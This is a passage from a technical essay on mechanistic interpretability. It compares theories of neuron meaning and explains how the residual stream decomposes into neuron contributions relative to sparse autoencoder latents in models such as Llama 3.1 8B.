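Cammarata's networks of different sizes support the first theory on the second test, at least for images. On the first test, researchers have found families of neurons that recur in separately trained copies of GPT-2, but this doesn't show what happens to the remaining neurons. The last test is the most informative, because packing is useful to a network only if it can unpack the result.

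Both theories may be right, but about different neurons. In Pythia, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons in the early layers that responded to unrelated phrases, and neurons in the middle layers that responded to single concepts such as French. An average over the whole model could hide this difference between layers.

### Neurons and the residual stream

Many SAEs describe the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. At any point, however, the stream is an exact sum:

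stream = token's starting vector + attention outputs + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

with one term for every neuron in the earlier layers. Halfway through Llama 3.1 8B, there are 229,376 such neurons and 4,096 dimensions. The neurons' vectors therefore already form a dictionary with 56 directions per dimension, and Shone and Dunlap's finding that these vectors keep their meaning across layers makes it more useful.

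This dictionary leaves out what attention adds. Researchers can trace that part to neurons at earlier tokens by holding the attention patterns fixed, but this leaves the patterns unexplained. Its descriptions are also long. If 7.8% of the activations matter, as in Tigges and colleagues' experiment on Qwen, about 18,000 neurons would contribute to each token halfway through Llama, where an SAE might use 100 latents. Many of those latents probably combine several neurons, since most of the latents sampled in Claude 3 Sonnet did not closely match any single earlier neuron.

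Even if each neuron had exactly one meaning, the residual stream would still contain superposition, because 229,376 vectors in 4,096 dimensions have to overlap.
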